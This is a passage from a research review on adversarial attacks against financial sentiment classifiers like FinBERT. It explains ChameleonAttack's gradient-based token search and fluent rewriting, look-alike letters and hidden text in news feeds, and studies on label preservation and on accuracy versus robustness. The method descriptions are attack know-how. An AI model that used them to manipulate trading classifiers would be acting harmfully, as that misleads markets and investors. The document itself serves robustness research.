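ChameleonAttack (Liu, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2026) appends text to the input so that the model produces an output the attacker chooses. It first searches for a short sequence of tokens that has this effect, then uses a language model to rewrite the sequence as ordinary prose.

The search is hard because BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens allows more than $10^{22}$ sequences of five tokens. The attacker also cannot improve a sequence by small steps, since there is nothing halfway between the tokens "profit" and "loss".

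To get around this, the attacker temporarily allows mixtures of tokens. A real token corresponds to a list of weights, one for each entry in the vocabulary, with a 1 for that token and 0 for all the others. In a mixture, the weights can be any non-negative numbers that add up to 1, such as 0.6 for "profit" and 0.4 for "loss". The model represents each token as a vector, so it can process a mixture as the weighted average of its tokens' vectors. The attacker then uses gradients to find which small changes in the weights make the desired output more likely.

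Let $T_D$ be the set of weight lists for real tokens and $T_C$ the larger set that includes all mixtures. Let $L$ be a loss that is low when the model is likely to give the attacker's desired output. For an input $x$ with $N$ added tokens, the best possible results are

$$L_D^* = \min_{s_1,\dots,s_N \in T_D} L(x, s_1,\dots,s_N), \qquad L_C^* = \min_{\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_N \in T_C} L(x, \alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_N).$$

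Every real token is also a permitted mixture, so the relaxed problem includes every solution of the original one. Its minimum therefore cannot be higher:

$$L_C^* \le L_D^*.$$

If the best mixture failed to produce the desired output, no sequence of $N$ real tokens could succeed. But gradient methods may fail to find the best mixture, so a failed search does not prove that the model is safe. The bound also does not guarantee that any real sequence comes close to the best mixture.

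Suppose the attacker adds one token and wants the lowest possible loss. The loss is 1.2 for token A, 0.9 for token B and 0.3 for a mixture of 51 percent A and 49 percent B. The search finds the mixture, but the attacker can only submit real text. Picking the token with the larger weight gives A, even though B has a lower loss.

To reduce this problem, Liu, Li and colleagues limit the number of tokens in each mixture while the search is still running. They keep the largest weights, set the others to zero, and rescale the rest so that they add up to 1. The number of tokens they keep is

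$$S = e^{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens in the desired output that the model still gets wrong. If the desired output is a single label, $S$ is about 2.7 until the attack works. The program then keeps either two or three tokens at random, so that the average is 2.7. When the model gives the desired label, $m$ is 0 and $S$ is 1, which leaves one real token at each position.

The resulting sequence is often gibberish. Liu, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the language model T5 to turn it into fluent text, which the attacker appends to the original input. The bound no longer applies after this step, because the rewritten text may have a different number of tokens.

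### ChameleonAttack's results on FinBERT

ChameleonAttack succeeded on 91.3 to 93.4 percent of all inputs to FinBERT, depending on the dataset and label. The highest success rate was for positive tweets.

The rates probably count more than changes from a correct label to a wrong one. As a share of all inputs, such changes cannot exceed the clean accuracy, which is below 92.5 percent on the full PhraseBank for most of the FinBERT models discussed above. Liu, Li and colleagues may have counted every input for which the model gave the attacker's chosen output, including inputs it had already mislabelled. Alternatively, their FinBERT may have learned the PhraseBank sentences in training, which would raise its clean accuracy.

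Liu, Li and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter by removing or replacing them one at a time, using FinBERT and PhraseBank. They measured similarity as the cosine similarity between embeddings of the original and attacked text. A language model, not human readers, rated how natural the text was on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Version of the attack | ASR | Naturalness | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
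| Full method | 92.5% | 4.5 | 0.85 |
| No rewriting | 93.1% | 1.3 | 0.25 |
| Ten tokens kept in each mixture throughout | 81.5% | 4.3 | 0.81 |
| Largest weight picked at the end | 72.8% | 4.2 | 0.80 |
| Random search instead of gradients | 12.3% | 3.9 | 0.65 |

Gradients make by far the largest difference. The random search also included the rewriting step, so adding fluent text alone usually does not fool FinBERT. Converting mixtures back to real tokens by simply picking the largest weight lowers the attack's success rate by almost 20 points.

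Rewriting, by contrast, lowered the success rate by only 0.6 points, although it must have replaced many of the optimised tokens. One explanation is that these tokens already suggest good or bad news, which the rewriting model then states clearly. In that case, the added text may change the correct label as well as the predicted one. A similarity of 0.85 does not rule this out, because texts with opposite meanings can have similar embeddings.

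### What each attack requires

| | Look-alike letters | Hidden text | ChameleonAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the text | Change letters in a company name | Add markup to a headline | Add a visible passage |
| Access to the model | None | None | Weights and gradients |
| Computing effort | Almost none | Almost none | Repeated gradient calculations and a rewriting model |
| What a reader sees | The original headline | The original headline | The original text and an addition |

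Zeng and colleagues conclude that the tricks that take little computation mainly threaten fast news feeds, while attacks such as ChameleonAttack threaten slower, high-value work such as compliance checks. But computation time matters only if the attacker has to react to news as it appears. A company that knows the date of its next earnings release can prepare the wording weeks ahead.

The main obstacle to attacks with look-alike letters or hidden text is getting the altered headline into the feed intact. Rizvani and colleagues suggest that a dishonest editor could alter it at the source, or that an intruder could change it on its way to the trading system. They consider a change inside a large data provider very unlikely. Of the 27 financial technology workers they surveyed, 16 said that data providers such as Bloomberg or Refinitiv prepare their news data. To reach these respondents' firms,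 an altered headline would have to survive the provider's processing. The experiment did not test this, because Rizvani and colleagues altered the headlines after obtaining them from Refinitiv.

Systems that collect web pages themselves are easier targets. Rizvani and colleagues examined the default settings, as of mid-2025, of four common programs that extract text from web pages. Three kept hidden text, the fourth removed only some of it, and none converted look-alike letters. Two trading platforms, QuantConnect and OpenBB, did not filter out hidden text or look-alike letters by default. The researchers informed the maintainers of the affected platforms in September 2025.

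In the same survey, 24 of the 27 participants considered it somewhat or very realistic that manipulated news could mislead an AI system into a wrong trade. But the question covered any manipulated or malicious news, including ordinary false reports, so the answers provide little evidence about hidden characters.

A company could have a motive to use look-alike letters in its own documents. Boucher and colleagues suggest that a dishonest company could disguise bad news in its filings so that stock analysts' search engines would miss it. Rizvani and colleagues add that someone accused of publishing such text could claim it was a mistake. That claim is more believable for a stray Cyrillic letter than for a hidden sentence about layoffs.

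ChameleonAttack suits a company's own press release better than a short headline, which leaves little room for an extra sentence. The attack requires the classifier's weights, so the company could use it directly on a public FinBERT, but against a private model it would have to transfer an attack built on another model.

An attacker who is willing to lie has the simpler option of inventing news. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, the attacker knows nothing about the model and can only post ordinary text in public, but invented news still changed the trading agent's decision, or the number of shares it traded, in 62 percent of the tests on average. ChameleonAttack is therefore most useful to someone who cannot risk publishing a false statement, such as a listed company, and only if its rewriting step produces true text.

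## Whether an altered financial sentence keeps its label

An altered text is an adversarial example only if a competent reader would give it the same label as the original. This condition is called label preservation. Most attacks use software to check it, but studies with human readers have found that the software accepts many texts that fail the condition.

An altered sentence can change in meaning and still keep its label. "Profit fell 10 percent" and "profit fell 12 percent" differ in meaning, but both are bad news for an investor. Studies in which people judge whether the meaning changed therefore tend to reject more attacks than studies in which people assign a label.

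### Small edits and large rewrites

In financial text, the amount of rewording is a poor guide to whether the label changes, as these invented pairs show.

| Original | Altered | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Net profit was EUR 5.1 million, against EUR 4.8 million a year earlier | Net profit was EUR 5.1 million, against EUR 5.8 million a year earlier | Positive, then negative |
| The company will not miss its profit target | The company will miss its profit target | Positive or neutral, then negative |
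| The company aims to double its sales | The company has doubled its sales | Arguably neutral, then positive |
| The net loss narrowed | The net loss fell | Positive in both |
| The company increased its share of the market | The company increased its portion of the market | Positive in both |
| Sales dropped by a third | Revenue came to only two-thirds of last year's figure | Negative in both |

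Changing one digit or dropping "not" can turn good news into bad, while two sentences about lower sales can have the same label without having any words in common. Replacing "share" with "portion" is acceptable when it means a share of the market, but it turns "earnings per share" into nonsense.

Many direction words have no fixed sentiment in finance. The lexicon that Malo and colleagues published with PhraseBank accounts for this by marking what a rise in each entry means: positive for 252 entries, such as "EBIT", and negative for 95, such as "liability". So "fell" is bad news after "profit" but good news after "loss". Replacing the noun can also reverse the label. At a bank, "charges fell" may mean smaller write-downs, while "fees fell" usually means less income.

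### What automatic checks miss

The most common check compares embeddings of the original and altered sentences and rejects the altered one if the similarity is too low. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested this on AG News stories by substituting other kinds of words for the ones TextFooler had replaced. Antonyms lowered the similarity by about as much as synonyms did. Even when ten words were replaced with random common ones, the similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or above, and attacks often set the threshold at about 0.85 or lower. Such a filter could easily accept a change from "profit rose" to "profit fell".

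Comparing the embeddings of single words works better against antonyms, at least in the adjusted embedding that TextFooler uses. Chiang and Lee found that this comparison separates true synonyms from antonyms with a score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scores only 0.63 at separating true synonyms from synonyms of a different sense of the original word. In the film review "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" can replace "recommend", but WordNet also lists "urge", which matches a different sense of the word.

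Such wrong-sense replacements are common. PWWS, the attack that takes its synonyms from WordNet, replaced 26,600 words in 4,140 AG News stories. Only about 20 percent of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense, and 75 percent were synonyms in a wrong one. TextFooler takes its candidates from a word embedding, where on average only 0.22 of a word's 30 nearest neighbors were synonyms in the right sense.

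These counts are strict because Chiang and Lee used software to identify each word's sense and relied on WordNet to judge the substitutes. A word that WordNet does not list may still fit the sentence, and they did not ask people to rate those words. The counts help explain why substitution attacks go wrong, but they do not measure how often altering a text changes its correct label.

Grammar checkers also miss many errors. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, LanguageTool reported only 0.97 errors per text. Even a perfect grammar checker or fluency score would not ensure that the label stays correct, because an edit can turn good news into bad news and leave the sentence just as fluent.

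A language model used as a judge can at least compare the meanings of the original and altered sentences, but it may misinterpret the altered sentence in the same way as the model that wrote it.

### Asking people about meaning

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers in the United States and the United Kingdom rate word replacements made by four attacks on BERT classifiers for AG News and Yelp. For each attack, the study used 100 pairs of original and replacement words, and another 100 with some of the surrounding text. The workers rated whether each change preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 to 7. Ten workers rated each word pair.

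Human raters can also be careless. In a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning. Hauser and colleagues then added an explanatory note and rejected workers who gave strange answers to obvious test pairs.

They counted a replacement as valid if its average rating was at least 5, which corresponds to "somewhat agree", and an attack as valid only if all its replacements were. If a share $p$ of replacements is valid and a share $q_k$ of successful attacks changes $k$ words, their estimate is

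$$P(\text{valid attack}) = \sum_k q_k\, p^k.$$

| Attack | Valid replacements, shown in context | Estimated valid attacks |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | About 4% |
| PWWS | 13% | Slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | Under 2% |
| BAE (also uses BERT to suggest words) | 3% | About 1% |

For TextFooler, the estimated probability that an attack preserves meaning is 24 percent if it changes one word, 6 percent for two and 1.4 percent for three. Hauser and colleagues conclude that between 96 and 99 percent of the successful attacks did not preserve meaning.

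The formula assumes that the replacements in a text are independent of each other. Hauser and colleagues admit that this is false but think it makes their estimate overstate the share of valid attacks, partly because several acceptable changes can add up to an unacceptable one. However, if acceptable replacements tend to occur in the same texts, up to 24 percent of TextFooler's two-word attacks could be valid instead of 6 percent. The ratings of single replacements are also poor, and they are firmer evidence than the 96 to 99 percent.

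If the attacks mostly give BERT strange text, training it on similar text should help. TextFooler's typical replacement on AG News occurred 18 times in the training data, compared with 736 times for the word it replaced. Hauser and colleagues therefore trained BERT on extra copies of the texts with important words randomly replaced by near neighbours. They also added a post-processing step that randomly rewords each input eight times and combines the classifier's outputs.

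With both steps, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0 to 3.9 percent on AG News and from 90.5 to 4.4 percent on Yelp. PWWS and BERT-Attack, which Hauser and colleagues had restricted to more similar words, also ended below 5 percent. However, these attacks did not account for the post-processing, and Hauser and colleagues leave open how well the defence would work against attacks that do.

TextFooler's sentence filter has a loophole. It compares each new version with the previous version rather than the original, so the text can drift a long way in small steps. Closing the loophole cut the attack's success rate on AG News from 85 to 25 percent without any defence. Stricter similarity limits cut it further to 7.5 percent, close to TextFooler's puzzling 7.0 percent on FinBERT, which makes tight limits a more plausible explanation for the FinBERT result.

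### Asking people for the label

In a later study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to label film and business reviews of up to 50 words as positive or negative. Some of the reviews had been altered by one of nine attacks. Participants correctly labeled 88.8 percent of the originals and 71.9 percent of the altered texts. Their accuracy on texts altered by TextFooler was 85.9 percent, not significantly different from the originals, but it fell to 55.4 percent for BAE, little better than guessing.

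TextFooler therefore seems to perform very badly in one study and to rarely change the label in the other, probably mainly because the studies asked readers different questions. A clumsy word may fail a test of meaning when researchers highlight it, but it rarely hides whether a reviewer liked the film. Such words still look odd, and Dyrmishi and colleagues found that readers suspected a computer had altered 60 percent of the attacked texts, compared with 21 percent of the originals.

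Good replacement words may still exist even when an attack chooses bad ones. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people who chose the replacement words themselves fooled the classifier in about half of the cases. But most comparisons found no significant difference in naturalness between their texts and the machine-generated ones, so having people choose the words does not guarantee good replacements.

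None of these studies used financial sentiment labels, so their results may not apply to financial sentiment classification. On AG News the label is the topic of the story, so changing "profit rose" to "profit fell" leaves the label "business" correct. In financial sentiment classification, the same change reverses the correct label.

### Correcting the attack success rate

If $v$ is the share of successful attacks that keep the correct label, the corrected attack success rate is

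$$\text{ASR}_{\text{valid}} = v \times \text{ASR}.$$

In the earlier example of 100 headlines, the classifier labels 80 correctly and the attack succeeds on 32 of them, an ASR of 40 percent. If readers find that 8 of the 32 altered headlines need a new label, $v$ is 0.75 and the ASR falls to 30 percent. Accuracy under attack rises from 48 to 56 percent.

The next table applies both human studies to the success rates that Hauser and colleagues measured on Yelp. The label column uses the share of altered texts that participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study labelled correctly. The correction is rough because that share comes from three sets of reviews and a different version of BERT.

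| Attack | ASR on Yelp | Corrected for label | Corrected for meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 90% | 78% | About 4% |
| PWWS | 92% | 69% | Under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 93% | 66% | Under 2% |
| BAE | 32% | 17% | About 0.3% |

BERT-Attack has the highest uncorrected rate, but TextFooler overtakes it once texts with the wrong label are removed. Whether an altered text is judged by its label or by its meaning matters far more than which attack is used. The label is the right test of whether a classifier errs.

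The corrected rate can be too low, because an attack stops as soon as it fools the classifier. If the program had rejected the 8 bad headlines during the search, it might have found valid versions of some of them.

Researchers also cannot safely reuse $v$ from a test of another classifier. Suppose an attack produces 100 altered sentences, 5 of which have a new correct label. A fragile classifier correctly changes its label on 4 of those 5 and wrongly changes it on 19 of the other 95, so 4 of its 23 apparent failures (17 percent) are invalid. A robust classifier also correctly changes its label on 4 of the 5, but wrongly changes it on only 4 of the other 95, so half of its 8 apparent failures are invalid. Skipping the check therefore exaggerates the robust classifier's failure rate by a larger proportion.

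### Checks in the financial studies

In the attack by Turetken and Leippold, GPT-4o checks the sentiment of its own paraphrases, so it may miss a change in meaning that it also missed when writing them. The attack also favours paraphrases whose embeddings in the target model are far from the original's, and these may include paraphrases whose sentiment has changed. Using a different model as judge would reduce the risk, and human annotators could measure it on a sample.

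Paraphrasing may shift sentiment. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, researchers had GPT-4 rephrase 50,000 tweets and found that both positive and negative ones moved toward neutral. If the same happens in financial text, part of FinGPT's drift to neutral could be correct. But the researchers measured sentiment with VADER, a program based on a word list, which may have missed sentiment that GPT-4 expressed in words not on the list.

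Some paraphrases clearly keep the label. Johnsen's example keeps its label without the words "10 percent" because a reader can calculate the increase in profit from the two remaining figures.

Leippold's earlier attack used GPT-3 to rewrite negative sentences, but humans had labeled only the original wording. The success rate of nearly 99 percent is therefore an error rate only if the rewritten sentences are still negative.

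The evidence that altered sentences keep their labels is weaker for ChameleonAttack. Liu, Li and colleagues describe its texts as imperceptible to human evaluators, but the main text of their paper reports only automatic scores for naturalness and similarity, with no human ratings. These scores cannot show whether the appended passage changes the correct label. Annotators could test this by labeling the combined text without knowing which part is new. If they found that the correct label had changed in half of the successful attacks, the 92.5 percent success rate on PhraseBank would fall to about 46 percent.

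If a headline contains hidden text, its correct label depends on whether the label describes the headline on the screen, which has not changed, or the full text that the classifier receives.

Xie and colleagues use past price movements as labels, so altering a tweet does not formally change its label. But the change from "filled" to "exercised" in their example tweet looks like the kind of wrong-sense replacement that Chiang and Lee counted.

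### Where annotators disagree

Human checks are limited because annotators do not fully agree even on unaltered sentences. On PhraseBank, pairs of annotators agreed 75.2 percent of the time when separating positive from neutral. If two people labelled the same 100 such sentences, they would disagree on about 25. A study that found the same rate of disagreement after paraphrasing would have no evidence that the paraphrases changed the sentiment.

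Malo and colleagues give a borderline example in which a partnership lets ESL Shipping "update its fleet and improve its efficiency". One annotator might read this as good news and another as routine company promotion. If a paraphrase switches the classifier's label from positive to neutral here, the classifier is inconsistent, but the new label is hardly an error. FinGPT's most common label change under attack is also from positive to neutral.

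Researchers can avoid the worst cases by attacking only sentences on which every annotator agreed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari drew 200 such sentences and kept the 190 that FinBERT labelled correctly. Unanimous agreement makes the original label secure, but researchers still need to check the paraphrase separately. Using only unanimous sentences also excludes more than half of PhraseBank, including about 58 percent of the positive sentences. Classifiers are less accurate on the excluded sentences and may be easier to fool there, so a model could look more robust on the unanimous subset than it is on ordinary news.

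Flips between positive and negative are much stronger evidence of a fault, since annotators agreed on that distinction 98.7 percent of the time. When FinBERT labels a smaller loss as negative because the sentence contains "fell" instead of "narrowed", annotator disagreement is not a plausible explanation.

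## Why clean accuracy and robustness can move together or apart

A classifier that has learned what financial news means for investors should label both ordinary and reworded sentences correctly. But a classifier can also reach high clean accuracy by relying on cues that an attacker can easily change. Much of the theory about these two effects comes from image classification and needs some adapting before it applies to text. The attack success rate (ASR) on correctly labelled inputs is the fairest score for comparing classifiers, because accuracy under attack rises with clean accuracy even when the ASR stays the same.

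### A task in which they conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each input has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. It also has one reliable feature, $x_1$, and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

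The weak features are independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of $\eta$ or $-\eta$, depending on the label. With 100 weak features and $\eta = 0.3$, the sign of any one of them matches the label about 62 percent of the time. But their average has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign matches the label 99.9 percent of the time. If the reliable feature matches the label with probability $p = 0.95$, a classifier trained for clean accuracy does better with the weak features than with the reliable one.

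Now suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to $2\eta$, or 0.6. This is too little to turn the reliable feature from +1 to −1, but it moves the mean of each weak feature from 0.3 to −0.3 when the label is +1. The average then gives the wrong label 99.9 percent of the time.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that the problem affects every classifier for this task, not just one that averages the weak features. If clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then

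$$\text{worst-case accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the limit is 19 × 0.01, or 19 percent.

The limit follows from counting cases. Out of 1,000 unaltered negative inputs, about 50 have a reliable feature that wrongly points to positive. A classifier with 99 percent clean accuracy can mislabel only 10 of the 1,000, so it can label at most 10 of these 50 (20 percent) positive. After the attack, 950 of 1,000 positive inputs have the same pattern as those 50 negative inputs, with the reliable feature pointing to positive and the weak ones to negative. The classifier cannot distinguish the two groups, so it labels at most 20 percent of the 950 positive, which is 190 inputs, or 19 percent of the 1,000.

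A classifier that uses only the reliable feature has 95 percent clean accuracy and 95 percent robust accuracy. Each additional point of clean accuracy lowers the limit on robust accuracy by 19 points, so at 96 percent clean accuracy the limit is 76 percent. More training data would not remove this conflict, because the limit applies even to a classifier built from the exact probabilities. The construction could also explain why attacks transfer between classifiers. Classifiers trained on the same kind of data learn the same weak features, so an altered input that causes an error in one tends to cause errors in the others.

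### Directional verbs as weak features

In company news, "rose" and "climbed" usually appear in positive stories and "fell" in negative ones, so a classifier gains clean accuracy by learning these verbs. The comparison between this year's figure and last year's would be a more reliable feature, because it remains when a paraphrase removes the verb. FinBERT's errors with single trigger words suggest that it relies on such verbs.

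However, an attacker can rarely reverse a verb without changing the news. There are exceptions, such as "the loss fell", but most substitutions only weaken or remove a cue, which does less damage. In the task with 100 weak features, the most accurate classifier would be right about 67 percent of the time if an attacker cancelled the features, compared with less than 1 percent if the attacker reversed them.

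An attacker also cannot adjust words by small amounts. In the task above, the attacker shifts all 100 weak features at once, each by less than its normal variation. A headline, by contrast, may contain only two or three words that carry sentiment, and a reader can see every replacement.

The most important difference is that $p$ is almost 1 for clear financial sentences, because their correct label is the one a competent reader would give them based on their meaning. If $p$ is 0.99 instead of 0.95, the limit on robust accuracy for a classifier with 99 percent clean accuracy rises from 19 to 99 percent, and the conflict disappears. The conflict could remain for sentences that divided annotators between positive and neutral, because the majority vote may depend on weak cues such as the word "improve". A classifier that learned such cues would score higher on the test set and be easier to fool.

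### Why both may be possible

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that real image data do not force a choice between accuracy and robustness. They call a dataset $r$-separated if any two examples with different labels are at least $2r$ apart. For such data, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is both accurate and robust. An attacker who moves an example by less than $r$ leaves it within $r$ of its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the classifier still gives it the same label.

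They measured these distances in four image datasets. In CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, an attacker is typically allowed to change each pixel value by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The closest training images with different labels were 0.212 apart, almost seven times as far. The classes in Tsipras and colleagues' task are not separated, because the values of their weak features overlap.

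Separation between classes does not make an ordinary classifier robust. A network with standard training reached 93.8 percent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 0 percent under attack. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues blame current training methods for this gap, but better methods may not always close it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of tasks for which perfectly robust classifiers exist and an algorithm can learn a perfectly accurate one. It concludes that these two facts do not guarantee that any algorithm can learn a robust classifier from data.

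Whether the classes in financial text are separated depends on the measure of distance. "Profit rose" and "profit fell" differ by one word, so the classes are very close when distance is the number of words changed. But an attacker may make only changes that preserve the label, and no such change turns a text of one class into a text of another. A classifier that always agreed with a competent reader would therefore be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. It is still unclear whether training on a few thousand labelled sentences can produce a classifier close to this.

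*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) separates adversarial examples that look like natural inputs from those that do not. A natural-looking example could have appeared in the test set, so a mistake on it is an ordinary error. A classifier that makes fewer errors on new data should be harder to fool with such examples.

In one experiment, researchers trained networks of the same design on training sets ranging from 250 to 40,000 images of letters, handwritten characters and clothing. As the error on new images fell, natural-looking attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of attacks that added noise-like patterns hardly changed.

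Some adversarial inputs resemble real financial news, while others do not. A journalist could write "The net loss fell", so FinBERT's mistake on it is an ordinary error. A company name with a Cyrillic letter, or a string of odd synonyms, almost never occurs in real news. More training data should therefore help against fluent paraphrases but do little against look-alike letters or odd synonyms.

Stutz and colleagues also object that the attacker in Tsipras and colleagues' task can change the correct label. Most unaltered inputs that resemble the attacked ones belong to the opposite class, so a classifier that changes its answer is arguably right. This objection is weaker for financial text, where a reader's judgement determines the correct label. For example, a sentence saying that a company's loss fell is good news, even if almost every training sentence with "fell" is negative.

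*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 image classifiers and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. According to its fitted formula, raising accuracy from 60 to 80 percent cuts the size of the change needed to fool a classifier by about two-thirds. Stutz and colleagues point out that these models also differ in architecture and training, whereas their own experiment varied only the amount of training data.

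### Average case and worst case

Clean accuracy measures how often a classifier is right on typical inputs, while an attack searches for the input on which it is wrong. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, measured how different these can be. For each text, they considered all the versions that an attacker could make by replacing up to a quarter of the words with one of five synonyms. They defined a score for this set of versions:

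$$PR = \frac{\text{versions that the classifier labels correctly}}{\text{all permitted versions}}.$$

The study estimated $PR$ from 5,000 random versions of each of 1,000 texts because there were too many versions to test them all. For BERT on IMDB film reviews, $PR$ was above 0.9 for 90.66 percent of the texts, so random replacements rarely changed the label. But the study's search algorithm found a successful attack on 89.9 percent of the reviews that BERT had labelled correctly, replacing an average of only 4.5 words in reviews that average 215 words.

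A classifier can improve on average and still be vulnerable to attack because each headline has so many possible versions. A headline with ten replaceable words and five synonyms for each has $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, versions. If 1 in 1,000 of them fools the classifier, it almost always labels a random version correctly, but an attacker has about 60,000 successful versions to find. A better classifier might reduce the share to 1 in 10,000, but about 6,000 successful versions would remain, and a good search could still find one.

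Yang, Huang and colleagues also compared BERT with a BiLSTM, an older recurrent network. They tested both on MR (sentences from film reviews), IMDB and SNLI, in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The attack success rates (ASRs) below are for their own search algorithm and cover only texts that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack.

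| Dataset | Clean accuracy, BiLSTM | Clean accuracy, BERT | ASR, BiLSTM | ASR, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 82.5% | 89.6% | 74.4% | 65.0% |
| IMDB | 91.2% | 92.3% | 98.9% | 89.9% |
| SNLI | 84.4% | 90.5% | 76.4% | 84.5% |

BERT was more accurate and withstood random replacements better on all three datasets. Under attack, it was harder to fool on the film reviews but easier on SNLI. TextFooler and another published attack gave the same ranking on SNLI, so the reversal is not specific to one search method. In this comparison, average robustness followed clean accuracy, but worst-case robustness did not always.

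A robustness test can be misleading if it does not search for changes that fool the classifier. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, tested two classifiers with almost the same clean accuracy. The strongest attack reduced a handwritten-digit network's accuracy from 98.63 to 0.41 percent, while a spam filter with 98.75 percent clean accuracy did not change its label for any altered spam message. They conclude that vulnerability depends strongly on whether the input is an image or text. But they attacked the digit network with a gradient search and tested the spam filter on only a few messages with preset edits, so the comparison does not show that text classifiers are safer.

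### Larger and more accurate language models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test of model size in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They fine-tuned classifiers from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 language model families, with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Their main attack used gradients to find ten tokens to append to each text, much like the search stage of ChameleonAttack. They counted successes only on texts that the model had labelled correctly before the attack, and they checked by hand or ensured by design that the added tokens did not change the correct label.

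The table gives results for three tasks with the Pythia models. The clean accuracies are the lowest from repeated training runs.

| Task | Clean accuracy, smallest model | Clean accuracy, largest model | ASR as size increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment (IMDB) | 86.1% | 95.5% | Falls from almost 100% to under 20% |
| Spam detection | 98.0% | 99.0% | No steady fall |
| Which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% | No clear change |

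The larger models gained more than 8 points of clean accuracy both on film reviews and on comparing word lengths, but they became harder to fool only on film reviews. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters had a higher attack success rate than one with 124 million. For Qwen2.5, size brought some benefit on film reviews and none on spam. Film reviews are the closest of these tasks to financial sentiment, but that similarity is weak evidence that larger financial classifiers would benefit in the same way.

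Howe and colleagues found that the attack success rate (ASR) rose smoothly with the amount of computation the attacker used, at every model size. A larger model may therefore increase the computation an attack requires without stopping it. Attacks on larger Pythia models needed more rounds of search to reach a given ASR, but attacks on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed similar numbers.

Models with similar clean accuracy can differ widely in basic skills. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, fine-tuned 19 models with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters. When trained to recognise duplicate questions, all exceeded 89 percent clean accuracy. But on simple checks of skills such as handling negation and synonyms, one model's accuracy was as low as 51 percent. Larger models generally did better on these checks,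 although the gains levelled off.

Their sentiment classifiers performed better. The best one correctly labelled 95.7 percent of a set of film reviews that people had minimally edited to change the correct label. A financial classifier needs this skill to tell "profit rose" from "profit fell".

Gupta and colleagues also found that the usual ASR can greatly exaggerate an attack's success. TextFooler's ASR against GPT2-XL, trained on a task similar to SNLI, fell from 94.9 percent to 6 percent when they excluded altered texts whose correct label had changed and texts that a separate detector recognised as attacks. The corrected figure is biased in the defender's favour because they had trained the detector on TextFooler's output. GPT-4 judged whether labels had changed, with an estimated error of 10 to 20 percent. Still, if the share of invalid examples differs between models, the uncorrected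 ASRs may rank them wrongly.

Newer work does not show a consistent pattern either. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) found that TextFooler was more successful against smaller versions of BERT-type and GPT-2 models. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025), Llama 3.2 models had almost the same clean accuracy on a set of exam questions, but in several runs a word-replacement attack reduced the largest model's accuracy much more than that of the smaller ones.

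*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters that score the quality of a text. Attacks that inserted sentences succeeded more often against the larger models, but the model with 3 billion parameters was generally the most robust across attacks. The effect of size depends on the attack as well as the task.

Image models benefit more steadily from size when most of the changes to their inputs are not optimised against them. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) averaged results for random changes, masks and other distortions, and found that the error rate fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. This fits the distinction between average-case and worst-case robustness, although images and text may differ in other ways.

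### Predictions for financial classifiers

If the conflict between accuracy and robustness described by Tsipras and colleagues matters in finance, the attack success rate should rise with clean accuracy among classifiers that gain their advantage from directional verbs and similar cues. The effect should be strongest on sentences the annotators disagreed on. Attacks built against one FinBERT model should also work well on other classifiers trained on the same sentences, because they would all have learned the same cues.

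The account of Stutz and colleagues leads to a different prediction. If researchers fine-tuned the same FinBERT on more labelled sentences, its attack success rate (ASR) under fluent paraphrasing should fall as clean accuracy rose, while its ASR under look-alike letter substitutions should hardly change.

The argument of Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues allows the relation between clean accuracy and robustness to vary. Two financial classifiers with equal clean accuracy could differ greatly in robustness if they were trained differently, and a suitable training method could improve both scores. In practice, adversarial training often lowers clean accuracy somewhat.

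The difference between average and worst case suggests that the number of attempts affects how much clean accuracy helps against an attack. A more accurate classifier should do better against one random paraphrase, but its advantage may shrink as the attacker tries more versions. Researchers could check this by repeating Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's test on several classifiers, again varying the number of paraphrases per sentence.

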